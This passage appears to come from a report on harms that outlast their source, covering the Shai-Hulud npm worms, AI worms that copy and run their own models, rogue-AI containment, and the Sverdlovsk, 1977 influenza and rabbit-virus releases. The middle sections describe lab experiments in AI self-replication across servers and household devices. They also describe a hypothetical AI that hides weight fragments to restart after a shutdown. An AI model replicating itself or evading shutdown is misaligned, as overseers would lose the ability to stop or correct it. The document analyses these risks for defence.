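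In February 2026, researchers at the security company Socket found a related worm in 19 packages, most of them with names similar to those of popular tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) quotes them as unsure whether it was a descendant or a copycat. The worm waited 48 to 96 hours before starting to spread from an ordinary computer, but did not wait on servers that build software automatically. The delay makes the worm harder to notice, although it also gives defenders at least two days to find and remove it before it spreads.

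Two larger waves followed in May, both of which Unit 42 attributes to a group called TeamPCP. On 11 May, Unit 42 reports, the attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of the TanStack project's packages in six minutes. They exploited the project's own automated publishing process, so they did not need a stolen token. The packages therefore carried a valid certificate of origin, and checking it would not have exposed the attack. On 19 May the attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

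An August variant, ChainDrop, reached more widely used software. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives more than three times as many. The higher figure may count separate versions of the same package. The affected packages normally have two billion installs a month in total. Most of those installs would have been of clean versions, so the figure indicates how many computers were within reach.

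The most recent known return was small. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Aikido found the worm in four npm releases in early September 2026, after a gap of 111 days. Counting back 111 days leads to the wave of 19 May. The releases had passed npm's malware scanning, although researchers had known this version of the worm for months.

These returns are weaker evidence of self-propagation than the growth within each wave. Conficker's infections continued without a break after its operators lost control, but most of the Shai-Hulud waves began with new code or a new way in, so somebody launched them. If the original attackers had vanished in October 2025, the first outbreak would have run its course, but the November one might not have happened.

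That became less true on 12 May 2026, when the worm's complete code became public, as Akamai reports. Unit 42 says the release has already led to separate copycat attacks. Arresting TeamPCP now would not prevent another wave, and anyone with a copy of the code or an old stolen token could have caused the September return.

### When cancelling a password erases the files

The usual response to a stolen password or access token is to cancel it immediately. The May 2026 version of the worm infected real computers, and trying to shut it out this way could destroy the victim's work. Akamai found that the worm left a program running in the background that kept using the stolen token. If someone revoked the token, the program immediately wiped the victim's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files.

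Earlier versions had cruder triggers. The Hacker News reported that the security company Koi found the November 2025 worm tried to destroy the home directory if it failed to log in or to establish itself permanently on the computer. That could happen to someone who had no useful passwords and had not tried to stop anything, so it only partly fits the definition. The February worm had a routine to wipe the home directory if it lost access to both GitHub and npm, but The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) notes that its makers had left this routine switched off. All these descriptions come from analysis of the code, which is good evidence of what the worms could do but not of how many people lost files.

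The attackers did not have to be present for any of this. The May worm's wipe depended on what the victim did, not on a signal from the attackers, so arresting them or switching off their servers would neither have triggered the wipe nor removed the danger. A developer who cancelled a token afterwards could still have lost everything in the folder.

Published advice differs on whether to change credentials or clean the machine first. OSV's *MAL-2026-6415* (2026), an entry for an unrelated malicious package, uses standard wording that tells victims to change all passwords and keys immediately, from a different computer. AlgeriaTech's *What Shai-Hulud 2.0 Did and Why It Matters*, a news site's account of the November worm, advises cleaning the machine before changing any credentials. Changing credentials first limits how long a thief can use the stolen ones, while cleaning first avoids setting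 off a wipe and keeps the worm from stealing the replacements.

Switching the infected computer off first satisfies both, since a program that is not running cannot erase anything. The owner can then cancel the tokens from another machine, copy the files from the disk without starting the infected system, and rebuild the computer. Unplugging the network cable instead is riskier, because a worm like February's, with its wiping routine switched on, might start erasing files when the connection is lost.

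For one laptop, this order adds a few minutes. For a large company, the choice is harder. Suppose 200 computers are infected, staff can cancel every token in five minutes, and switching off all the machines takes two hours. Cancelling first puts the files on all 200 computers at risk, but waiting until every machine is off gives anyone who holds the tokens two more hours to publish infected packages. Staff could cancel each token as soon as the computer holding it is off, starting with the tokens that control the most popular packages. If the company has complete backups that the worm can't reach, it can cancel every token immediately and restore any lost files.

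The same problem could arise in shutting down an AI. Cancelling the agent's passwords is one of the milder measures in the Brown University white paper, but it could do more damage than a drastic one if the agent has left a program like the May worm's on its victims' computers. Defenders would have to look for such programs before cancelling the passwords, while the agent was still active, or accept the damage.

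Registries can also trigger a wipe remotely. In late 2025, npm was preparing to revoke its older type of token by 9 December, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). Mass revocation is a strong measure against this kind of worm because it disables stolen tokens even when their owners don't know about the theft. If the May version had been circulating then, however, revocation could have wiped those owners' computers all at once.

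### What takedowns can and cannot stop

Removing a package from a registry prevents new installs from that registry, and how many it prevents depends on the package's popularity. The package Claude published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. In another attack in 2026, criminals published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python package. PyPI (2026) reports that the first user warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and that PyPI blocked access at 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then there had been over 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. A takedown in half the time would have prevented roughly half of them.

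The LiteLLM package did not copy itself. If it had, and one in 500 of those 119,000 downloads had been on another maintainer's computer, it would have infected about 240 more maintainers, each with packages of their own. A registry that took two and a half hours to deal with each package would fall further behind with each generation.

Registries can act faster if they do not wait for reports, as PyPI's automatic removal of Claude's package showed. But npm's scanner missed a known worm in September 2026, and the TanStack packages of May had valid certificates. Users can also protect themselves with "dependency cooldowns", which PyPI recommends and which make a computer wait before it accepts a new release. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version automatically. A three-day wait would have kept most users from installing the November 2025 packages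 before Eriksen found them. Somebody still has to install new packages early and examine them, as the 15 scanners were doing when they ran Claude's code.

Deleting a malicious package from npm has no effect on the copies people have already installed, whereas registering one domain made every copy of WannaCry that could reach it quit. Uninstalling the package may not be enough either. Akamai found that the May worm added itself to the programming tools Claude Code and VS Code, and that these additions survived an uninstall. The February worm could download itself again whenever the developer worked on the code.

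The stolen tokens also remain valid after a takedown. A worm on an infected computer can use them to publish another version an hour later, perhaps in a different package by the same maintainer, so the registry also has to stop the account from publishing. Cancelling its token would do that, but it would also trigger the May worm to erase the maintainer's files. Refusing new releases while leaving the token valid would avoid that trigger and give the owner time to switch the computer off.

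## AI worms that carry their own model

The Shai-Hulud worms spread without their makers' involvement, but every copy followed instructions written in advance. If a worm carried its own AI model, each copy could examine the machine it had reached and work out what to do next. Switching off the AI that released the worm would then leave many copies still able to direct their own attacks. As of December 2026, no such worm has been confirmed outside a laboratory, but three groups of researchers tested parts of one that year.

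### Many copies, many stop times

An ordinary worm is separate from the attacker, so we can ask what happens after the attacker is gone. When an AI worm carries its own model, each copy is an attacker with its own stop time, and the attack ends only when the last copy stops.

After intruders opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015, crews could close them for good once the intruders had lost their connection. Suppose instead that an AI system is opening the breakers and has put working copies of itself on 40 other machines. If the police unplug the original server, any of the copies could log in with the same stolen passwords and open the breakers again. The false commands are still attacker-dependent harm, but they end only when the original and all 40 copies have stopped.

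The losses add up differently too. At Knight Capital, the loss was close to a rate multiplied by a duration. With copies, the duration is the total time that all of them run. If one agent steals $1,000 an hour for ten hours, it takes $10,000. If the number of agents doubles every hour, the ten hours contain

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 agent-hours,

and the thefts come to just over $1 million. Stopping only the original agent after five hours would remove one of 32 agents, along with the copies it would have made later. That would save about $31,000, or 3 per cent.

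All this assumes that each copy of the worm can run its own model. If the copies instead rely on one model on one server, shutting down that server leaves them all without instructions, and the attack has a single stop time. Where the model ran is therefore the most important detail of each experiment.

### Toronto's worm on 33 machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built around a freely available language model small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that most AI models use. They released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. In 15 runs, each lasting seven days without human intervention, it reached an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of infection were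 seven generations long.

The worm gained full control in 44 per cent of its attempts, and when it did, it started a working copy 88 per cent of the time. It still reached most machines because different copies kept returning to the same target with different approaches. Failures were concentrated on the harder targets, and more than a third of the network was still free of the worm after a week. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts per machine would have taken over 82 per cent of the machines.

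Unlike WannaCry, the Toronto worm used different flaws on different machines, so a patch for any one flaw would have protected only some of the network. The researchers set up three extra targets with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public descriptions of these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attempt, so its copies might not all share a weakness like WannaCry's web domain.

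The network was easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and every machine could reach every other. The network had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-defended network. They also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

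In the 15 runs, the worm did not run its model on the machines it had captured. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs, so they ran the model for every copy on a shared pool, and switching off that pool would have left every copy without a model. They separately tested whether the worm could run its model on captured machines that had their own GPUs, and it set up the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). A worm could plausibly spread while running its own model this way, but no run showed it doing so for a week, and Guan and colleagues say that such a worm may spread more slowly than the one they measured.

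In their design, infected machines without a GPU send their queries to infected machines that have one. If one of these goes offline, the queries go to another, so the researchers correctly conclude that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. But only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. Disconnecting all five, along with any server the attacker was using, would have left the other 28 with nothing to direct them. Defenders facing a worm like this would need to reach only the machines that can run the model, rather than every infected machine at once.

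They would also have had time to do it, because the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. It spread slowly because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first, then more slowly as only difficult targets remained. Slammer, by comparison, had nearly finished spreading within minutes. Faster processors and more efficient models would shorten the five days.

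### Copying a model from server to server

Palisade Research, a security research lab, focused on the step that the Toronto team had to test separately. In its experiments, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had to break into a server, copy over a model and the software that lets it act, and start the model running. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

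The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, even with so few attempts. The percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused the task. Opus 4.6 refused four times, and counting those as failures lowers its rate to 73 per cent.

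The researchers had both versions of Claude install a freely available model, Qwen3.5-122B, because Claude has no access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and so could not copy itself. The rise to 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude could break in and install another model. Anthropic could still have stopped the original agent by closing its account, but the Qwen copy would have kept running.

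Models that tried to copy their own weights succeeded less often. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts (19 per cent) and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33 per cent), again excluding refusals.

In a further demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread from there to Finland and then to India. Each transfer used a different flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each finished copy ran independently of the machine it came from, so unplugging the Canadian machine after the first transfer would not have stopped the others. Of the three experiments, this is the clearest example of an attack without a single stop time, although it was only one successful chain, on machines the researchers had prepared. In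 repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

The researchers told the agents which server to attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, kept its own login details where an intruder could find them, and had a GPU and disk large enough for the model. The largest model needed about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

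They also told the models to replicate, so the experiments test whether models can do so, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about an AI getting out of control on its own, though defenders would face the same problem in either case.

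### Why 13,000 copies is a ceiling

Palisade also built a public simulator based on the measured success rates and copying times. In it, each copy can make more copies. With an unlimited supply of targets, Opus produced 13,000 copies in a simulated twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Starting from one agent, that is 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. Twelve more hours at the same pace would give 13,000 × 13,000 = 169 million copies.

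The researchers call the 13,000 an upper limit, not a realistic forecast. If only 5,000 machines had both a usable flaw and a suitable GPU, the outbreak could not pass 5,000, however fast each copy worked. The simulation also appears to overstate the spread by giving every copy Opus's success rate. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts. But the limit applies only to the models Palisade tested, and a better model could exceed it.

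The real limits are easier to compare in terms of the reproduction number:

R = attempts per copy before removal × success rate × share of attempts aimed at a suitable machine.

Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that makes one attempt an hour for ten days makes 240 attempts. If every attempt reached a suitable machine and succeeded at Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33 per cent, R would be about 79. The table shows R when suitable machines are scarcer or detection is faster.

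| Share of targets that are suitable | R if detection takes ten days | R if detection takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 50 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The shares of suitable targets are invented, because nobody has measured how many machines a model like this could find and use. The success rate would also be lower against real defences. But the table shows why the same worm could take over a laboratory network and die out on the internet. Patching and the scarcity of large GPUs reduce the share of suitable targets, and faster detection reduces the number of attempts.

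This kind of worm should be fairly easy to notice because it has to move a very large file, start a new model and use a lot of computing power. It would be harder to notice at companies that develop AI, where all of this is routine. The agents in Palisade's tests also moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not rely on one pattern to recognise the worm.

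### Large models and cheap devices

Servers with large GPUs are relatively scarce. Household devices such as TV boxes are common and often badly secured, but they have little computing power. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether a worm could run its model on such devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three tests.

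In one test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, from hobbyists' boards to data-centre processors. In another, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (weights) across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 20-token sentence would take about 51 seconds.

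The replication test used eight Android devices emulated in software on Google's servers. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. None of the other openly available models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices it was attacking, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Shutting down that server would have ended the spread, because nothing in the test suggested that the small models could continue it.

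Getting into the devices took no skill because the researchers had left a control connection open on each one without a password. For this reason, they described their result as an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The experiment did not show that any model could replicate itself on household devices, because the model that could complete the whole sequence was too large to run on them and those that were small enough could complete only some of the steps.

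Anthropic expects this gap to close quickly. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will be able to complete the sequence by the end of 2026, and self-copying versions will follow soon after. The projection extends a trend in general capability scores, so it is only indirect evidence about this task. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical.

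A capable small model would also be very slow on this hardware. Anthropic estimated that setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model. Tom's Hardware calculates that even at 28 hours per device, one agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, the Kimwolf botnet's peak size. But copies would share the work. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would reach two million in 21 doublings, or about 25 days. That pace is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that each box can run its own agent, whereas the model in the TV-box test needed 15 boxes.

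Two million boxes would provide only about as much computing power for running AI as 40 recent data-centre GPUs. A worm could do better by using ordinary code for routine steps and a model only when something unexpected happened, as Tom's Hardware points out. It would then spread at an ordinary worm's speed wherever its code worked, and most infected devices would not need a model. If the machines running the model were switched off, the worm would keep spreading as an ordinary worm.

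### Containing the copies and neutralising them

Anthropic warned that a worm running on household devices would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off", as Nairametrics reported in *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). Defenders would have to prevent copies in many places from acting, or remove them.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls these containment and threat neutralisation. Containment means cutting an AI system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. The system may survive as long as it can't act freely. Neutralisation means eliminating it, and Gruetzemacher argues that this has to happen before anyone relaxes the containment. (Containment in this sense is something defenders do, and is separate from a worm's containment time.)

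The order matters because containment does not change the conditions that allowed the attack. Gruetzemacher writes that relaxing containment too early "essentially resets the clock". Suppose a country disconnects its networks while 1,000 copies of an AI worm are running. The spread stops because the copies can no longer reach new machines. If the country reconnects a week later without removing the copies or repairing the flaws, the worm starts spreading again from 1,000 machines.

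Removing most copies of a worm only delays its return. If a fraction f of the copies survive and then double in number every d hours, the worm returns to its previous size after d × log₂(1/f) hours, provided the machines are still vulnerable. The table uses the growth rate from Palisade's simulator and a slower, hypothetical worm that doubles every two days.

| Copies removed | Doublings needed to recover | Doubling every 53 minutes | Doubling every two days |
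|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.9 hours | 6.6 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 5.9 hours | 13 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 8.8 hours | 20 days |

Each tenfold improvement in the clean-up gives defenders the same modest amount of extra time, but repairing the machines can bring R below 1. A network shutdown is therefore most useful if defenders use it to patch machines. If the worm can look for other flaws, they would have to fix many kinds of weakness, not just the one it used first.

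Past clean-ups have left many devices infected. When internet providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, an earlier worm on household devices, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The national campaigns against Conficker did much worse. If 8 per cent of two million infected TV boxes stayed infected, 160,000 would be left. At 15 boxes per copy, they could run more than 10,000 copies of the model Anthropic tested.

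An AI that expected a shutdown could also prepare to restart afterwards. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, together with a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the model and starts it. By contrast, the Shai-Hulud worm that erased files was triggered by a defensive measure, the cancelling of a token. The scenario is hypothetical, and running a model from pieces scattered across the internet would be extremely slow. But the pieces would be inactive until the restart, so defenders could not find them by looking for suspicious activity.

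The global options are weak as well. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three: specialised AI tools to fight a rogue AI, an internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer thought a complete worldwide network shutdown would be particularly difficult, and doubted that "digital vermin", programs that would compete with a rogue AI for computing power, could do so effectively.

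If defenders could not be sure they had found every copy, they could keep the containment in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment before reconnecting. Gruetzemacher considers replacement nearly certain to work but unlikely unless the AI had already done enormous damage. A company can replace 200 laptops after an infection, but replacing a country's networks could take years, and the services that depended on them would have to manage without them in the meantime.

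## Released pathogens: Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1977 influenza and the Australian rabbit virus

A released pathogen keeps spreading after its source is gone only if infected people or animals infect others. The anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not pass between people, so the harm was residual, and the outbreak ended after about six weeks with at least 66 deaths. The other two releases caused self-propagating harm. An influenza virus that reappeared in 1977, probably through a mistake in a laboratory or a vaccine trial, circulated for about 32 years, and a rabbit virus that escaped from an Australian island in 1995 was still causing outbreaks nearly two decades later. As far as anyone knows, none of these releases was an attack.

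### Six weeks of anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Soviet officials blamed the anthrax on contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. They documented 77 patients, 66 of whom died. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, report other claims ranging from about 105 deaths to as many as a thousand, but these are hard to check because so many records are missing.

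Most of the patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew along that line on Monday 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month. Five patients from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, and those classes began that Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax escaped during the day on 2 April.

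The first patients fell ill two days later and the last on 15 May, 43 days after the release. The table groups the deaths by the week the illness began, using the paper's list of cases. Where families did not know the date, the researchers assumed the illness began three days before death. Four victims have no date at all.

| Week | Fatal illnesses that began |
|---|---|
| 4–10 April | 28 |
| 11–17 April | 20 |
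| 18–24 April | 6 |
| 25 April–1 May | 4 |
| 2–8 May | 2 |
| 9–15 May | 2 |

If everyone responsible had vanished on the evening of 2 April, all of these people would still have fallen ill, because they had already inhaled the spores. This was delayed residual harm, and the cases were spread over six weeks because the bacteria took longer to make some people ill than others. The number of new cases fell almost from the start, and Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had caught anthrax from another person, though a hospital that saw new cases every week could easily have mistaken the outbreak for an epidemic. Few people, if any, seem to have inhaled spores that the wind stirred up later.

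The delay gave doctors a chance to treat people before they became ill. A laboratory confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Of the 62 victims whose date of onset is known or estimated, 26 fell ill on 13 April or later, so antibiotics given on 12 April to everyone who had been in the strip might have saved some of them.

The story about the meat made this harder. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, inspectors burned meat at checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. But when a man had inhaled anthrax at work, his colleagues had been in danger too, and his family on the other side of the city may never have been exposed. At least 18 of the 77 patients worked at the same ceramics factory. Clinics in the affected district offered a vaccine from mid-April, and about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people eligible took at least one dose. The surviving records do not show how many lives the vaccine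 saved.

### The return of an old influenza virus

In May 1977, laboratories in north-eastern China isolated an influenza virus of the H1N1 subtype, which had disappeared from humans in 1957. The Soviet Union soon had cases too and was the first to report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, so people called it the Russian flu. It then spread around the world.

The 1977 influenza virus was most likely stored in a freezer for decades, because it had changed too little to have been infecting people or animals all that time. Influenza viruses accumulate mutations at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can estimate how long a strain has been circulating. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, found that about 27 years' worth of mutations were missing. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared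 one of the virus's surface proteins with those of strains from 1948 to 1951 and found differences in only four of 566 amino acids, the protein's building blocks.

Most of the people who fell ill were under 26, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957 and were still largely immune. The illness was usually mild, and Rozo and Gronvall give a death rate of under 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of seasonal influenza.

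The worldwide death toll is very uncertain. Hot Air's *The 'Russian Flu' killed 700,000 people in 1977* (2021), a political commentary, has the most quoted figure in its headline, while Dhawan and colleagues say only that estimates vary widely. The world had about 4.2 billion people in 1977, so at 5 deaths per 100,000 the total would be

4.2 billion × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 210,000.

A toll of 700,000 would require a death rate of about 17 per 100,000. That is possible, because the lower rate comes from recorded deaths in the United States, where many influenza deaths are attributed to other causes, and because death rates were probably higher in poorer countries. Another subtype, H3N2, was circulating at the time, so it is difficult to tell which virus caused which deaths. A range of about 200,000 to 700,000 fairly summarizes the limited evidence.

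The 1977 influenza virus also kept circulating alongside H3N2, whereas earlier pandemic influenza viruses had replaced the strains before them. Researchers were still collecting its descendants in 2007, and *A new look at an old virus* dates the lineage's disappearance to 2009.

### Vaccine trial or laboratory escape

Nobody has established who released the 1977 virus. Rozo and Gronvall compare three explanations: a vaccine trial that went wrong, a laboratory accident, and a deliberate release.

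They favour the vaccine trial, partly because of the timing. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus, also H1N1, infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The US government began a programme to vaccinate the whole country, and interest in H1N1 vaccines revived elsewhere. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* records that experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines against the swine virus, because several researchers outside Western Europe reportedly planned to make them. The human H1N1 virus reappeared about a year later. Many samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common trait of viruses weakened for use in vaccines.

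Chi-Ming Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, told the American microbiologist Peter Palese that the 1977 influenza virus came from vaccine trials in the Far East that had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Palese published this account in 2004, and Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another* quotes it. The account is hearsay, and no document has confirmed it.

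The case for a single laboratory accident rests on much of the same evidence, since both explanations require a stored virus. Rozo and Gronvall object that almost identical viruses were isolated in three places in China at nearly the same time, which would be odd if the virus had leaked from one building. But Wertheim estimated that the virus had circulated for about a year before anyone detected it. If so, it had plenty of time to reach all three places from one source, which makes the objection much weaker. His estimate is imprecise because his data recorded only the year of each sample. The WHO ruled out a laboratory accident in 1978, but it relied on assurances from Soviet and Chinese laboratories, which had an interest in the answer.

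A deliberate release is the least likely of the three explanations. The Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, and the virus mostly affected people of military age. But experts do not think that the programme seriously pursued influenza, and a mild illness that also struck Soviet citizens would have made a poor weapon.

Recent work leans towards the vaccine trial as the explanation but has not settled the matter. Kalyar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, scored the outbreak against a checklist for unnatural epidemics and found a high probability that it was unnatural. The New York Times (March 2026) reported on a study by Wertheim and colleagues, who concluded that the virus had evolved in an unusual way before the pandemic began.

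Uncertainty about the source made little difference to the spread. If the virus circulated for a year before May 1977, whoever released it could have retired, died or destroyed every remaining sample before the first report without changing the pandemic.

### The rabbit virus leaves Wardang Island

European rabbits are a serious pest in Australia, where they strip native plants and compete with livestock. In 1995 scientists were testing the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease on rabbits in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, about 4 km off the coast of South Australia. The virus kills most of the adult rabbits it infects within two or three days and does not infect people.

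Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, reconstructed the escape. The virus began to spread between the pens on 23 September, infected a rabbit outside them a day later and reached the mainland on about 1 October. By 22 October it was in the Southern Flinders Ranges, 250 km from the island, and by mid-December it had reached the Murray River, 210 km to the east. It averaged 2 to 9 km a day on these routes. It also infected rabbits on an uninhabited island 20 km offshore. Wild rabbits usually stay within an area a few hundred metres across, so they cannot have carried the virus that far, and flies that had fed on dead rabbits probably did.

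This case is useful because the people responsible were known, wanted to stop the virus and had prepared for an escape. Effler (2015), in *Australia’s War against Rabbits*, notes that their plan, Operation Garter, failed. It failed partly because they noticed the escape late. Searchers found the first mainland rabbit with a confirmed infection on 12 October, eleven days after the virus had probably arrived. At 2 to 9 km a day, the virus could have been 20 to 100 km inland by then, and Schwensow and colleagues think it may already have reached sites more than 300 km from the island. Any cordon around the place where the rabbit was found would have been too small.

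Rabbit numbers across Australia fell by 60 per cent, and by more in dry regions. The escape accounts for only part of this fall, because the authorities officially released the virus from 1996 and landowners spread it further.

### Recovery, resistance and a second virus

Rabbit numbers have partly recovered but remain below their earlier levels in most places. Schwensow and colleagues cite evidence that the rabbits are developing some genetic resistance. In cooler and wetter regions, a harmless relative of the virus also gives many rabbits partial, temporary immunity.

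The virus has changed as well. At Turretfield, a research site north of Adelaide, outbreaks were irregular at first but came every year from 2006. Schwensow and colleagues sequenced virus samples from 58 dead rabbits there and found that one year's strains rarely descended from the previous year's. The virus apparently died out at the site after each outbreak and came back from elsewhere once the rabbits had bred. Clearing it from even fifty farms would therefore have had little lasting effect.

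In 2010 a second rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, RHDV2, appeared in Europe. *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* (Hall, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) reported its discovery in an Australian wild rabbit in May 2015. RHDV2 can partly overcome immunity to the first virus, so rabbits that had survived an earlier epidemic were again partly susceptible. According to *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia*, it also kills very young rabbits, which resist the first virus.

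### How many people an epidemic infects

If nobody intervenes, an epidemic ends when too few people are left to infect. The number infected by then depends mainly on R₀, the reproduction number before anyone is immune. A short derivation gives the total.

If a share z of a population of N people has been infected by the end of an epidemic, that is zN people. Each of them has, on average, R₀ infectious contacts, meaning contacts that would pass on the pathogen if the other person were not already immune. The whole epidemic therefore involves R₀zN infectious contacts.

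Now consider one person. If a contact falls on anyone in the population with equal chance, the chance that it misses her is 1 − 1/N. She escapes infection only if every contact misses her, and the chance of that is

(1 − 1/N)^(R₀zN),

which in a large population is very close to exp(−R₀z), where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. But the share of people who escape is also 1 − z. The two must be equal, so

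z = 1 − exp(−R₀z).

The share of people infected, z, is one minus the chance of escaping infection through every contact that infected people make. z appears on both sides of the equation because a larger epidemic produces more of these contacts, which makes infection harder to escape.

Simple rearrangement can't isolate z, but we can find it by putting a guess into the right-hand side and then repeating the calculation with each result. For R₀ = 2, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.63. Putting in 0.63 gives 0.72, then 0.76, then 0.78, and the values settle at 0.80. The table shows the results for three values of R₀ and the share of people who must be immune before R falls to 1, which is 1 − 1/R₀.

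| R₀ | Immune share at which R reaches 1 | Share infected by the end | Infected in a town of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 58,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 80,000 |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 94,000 |

The share of the town that eventually catches the disease is well above the share needed to bring R down to 1. With R₀ at 2, the containment time comes when half the town has had the disease. Many people are still infectious then, so another 30 per cent of the town catches it before the epidemic ends.

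The formula has no term for the number of people the releaser infected because, if they were a small part of the population, that number barely changes how many people are eventually infected. A larger start makes the epidemic happen sooner, as it does with a worm. In Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the number of people who fell ill depended on the size of the release and the direction of the wind.

### Where the formula goes wrong

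The derivation assumes that nobody is immune at the start, that people who recover stay immune, that everyone mixes evenly, and that nobody changes their behaviour or receives a vaccine. Real epidemics break all of these assumptions to some extent.

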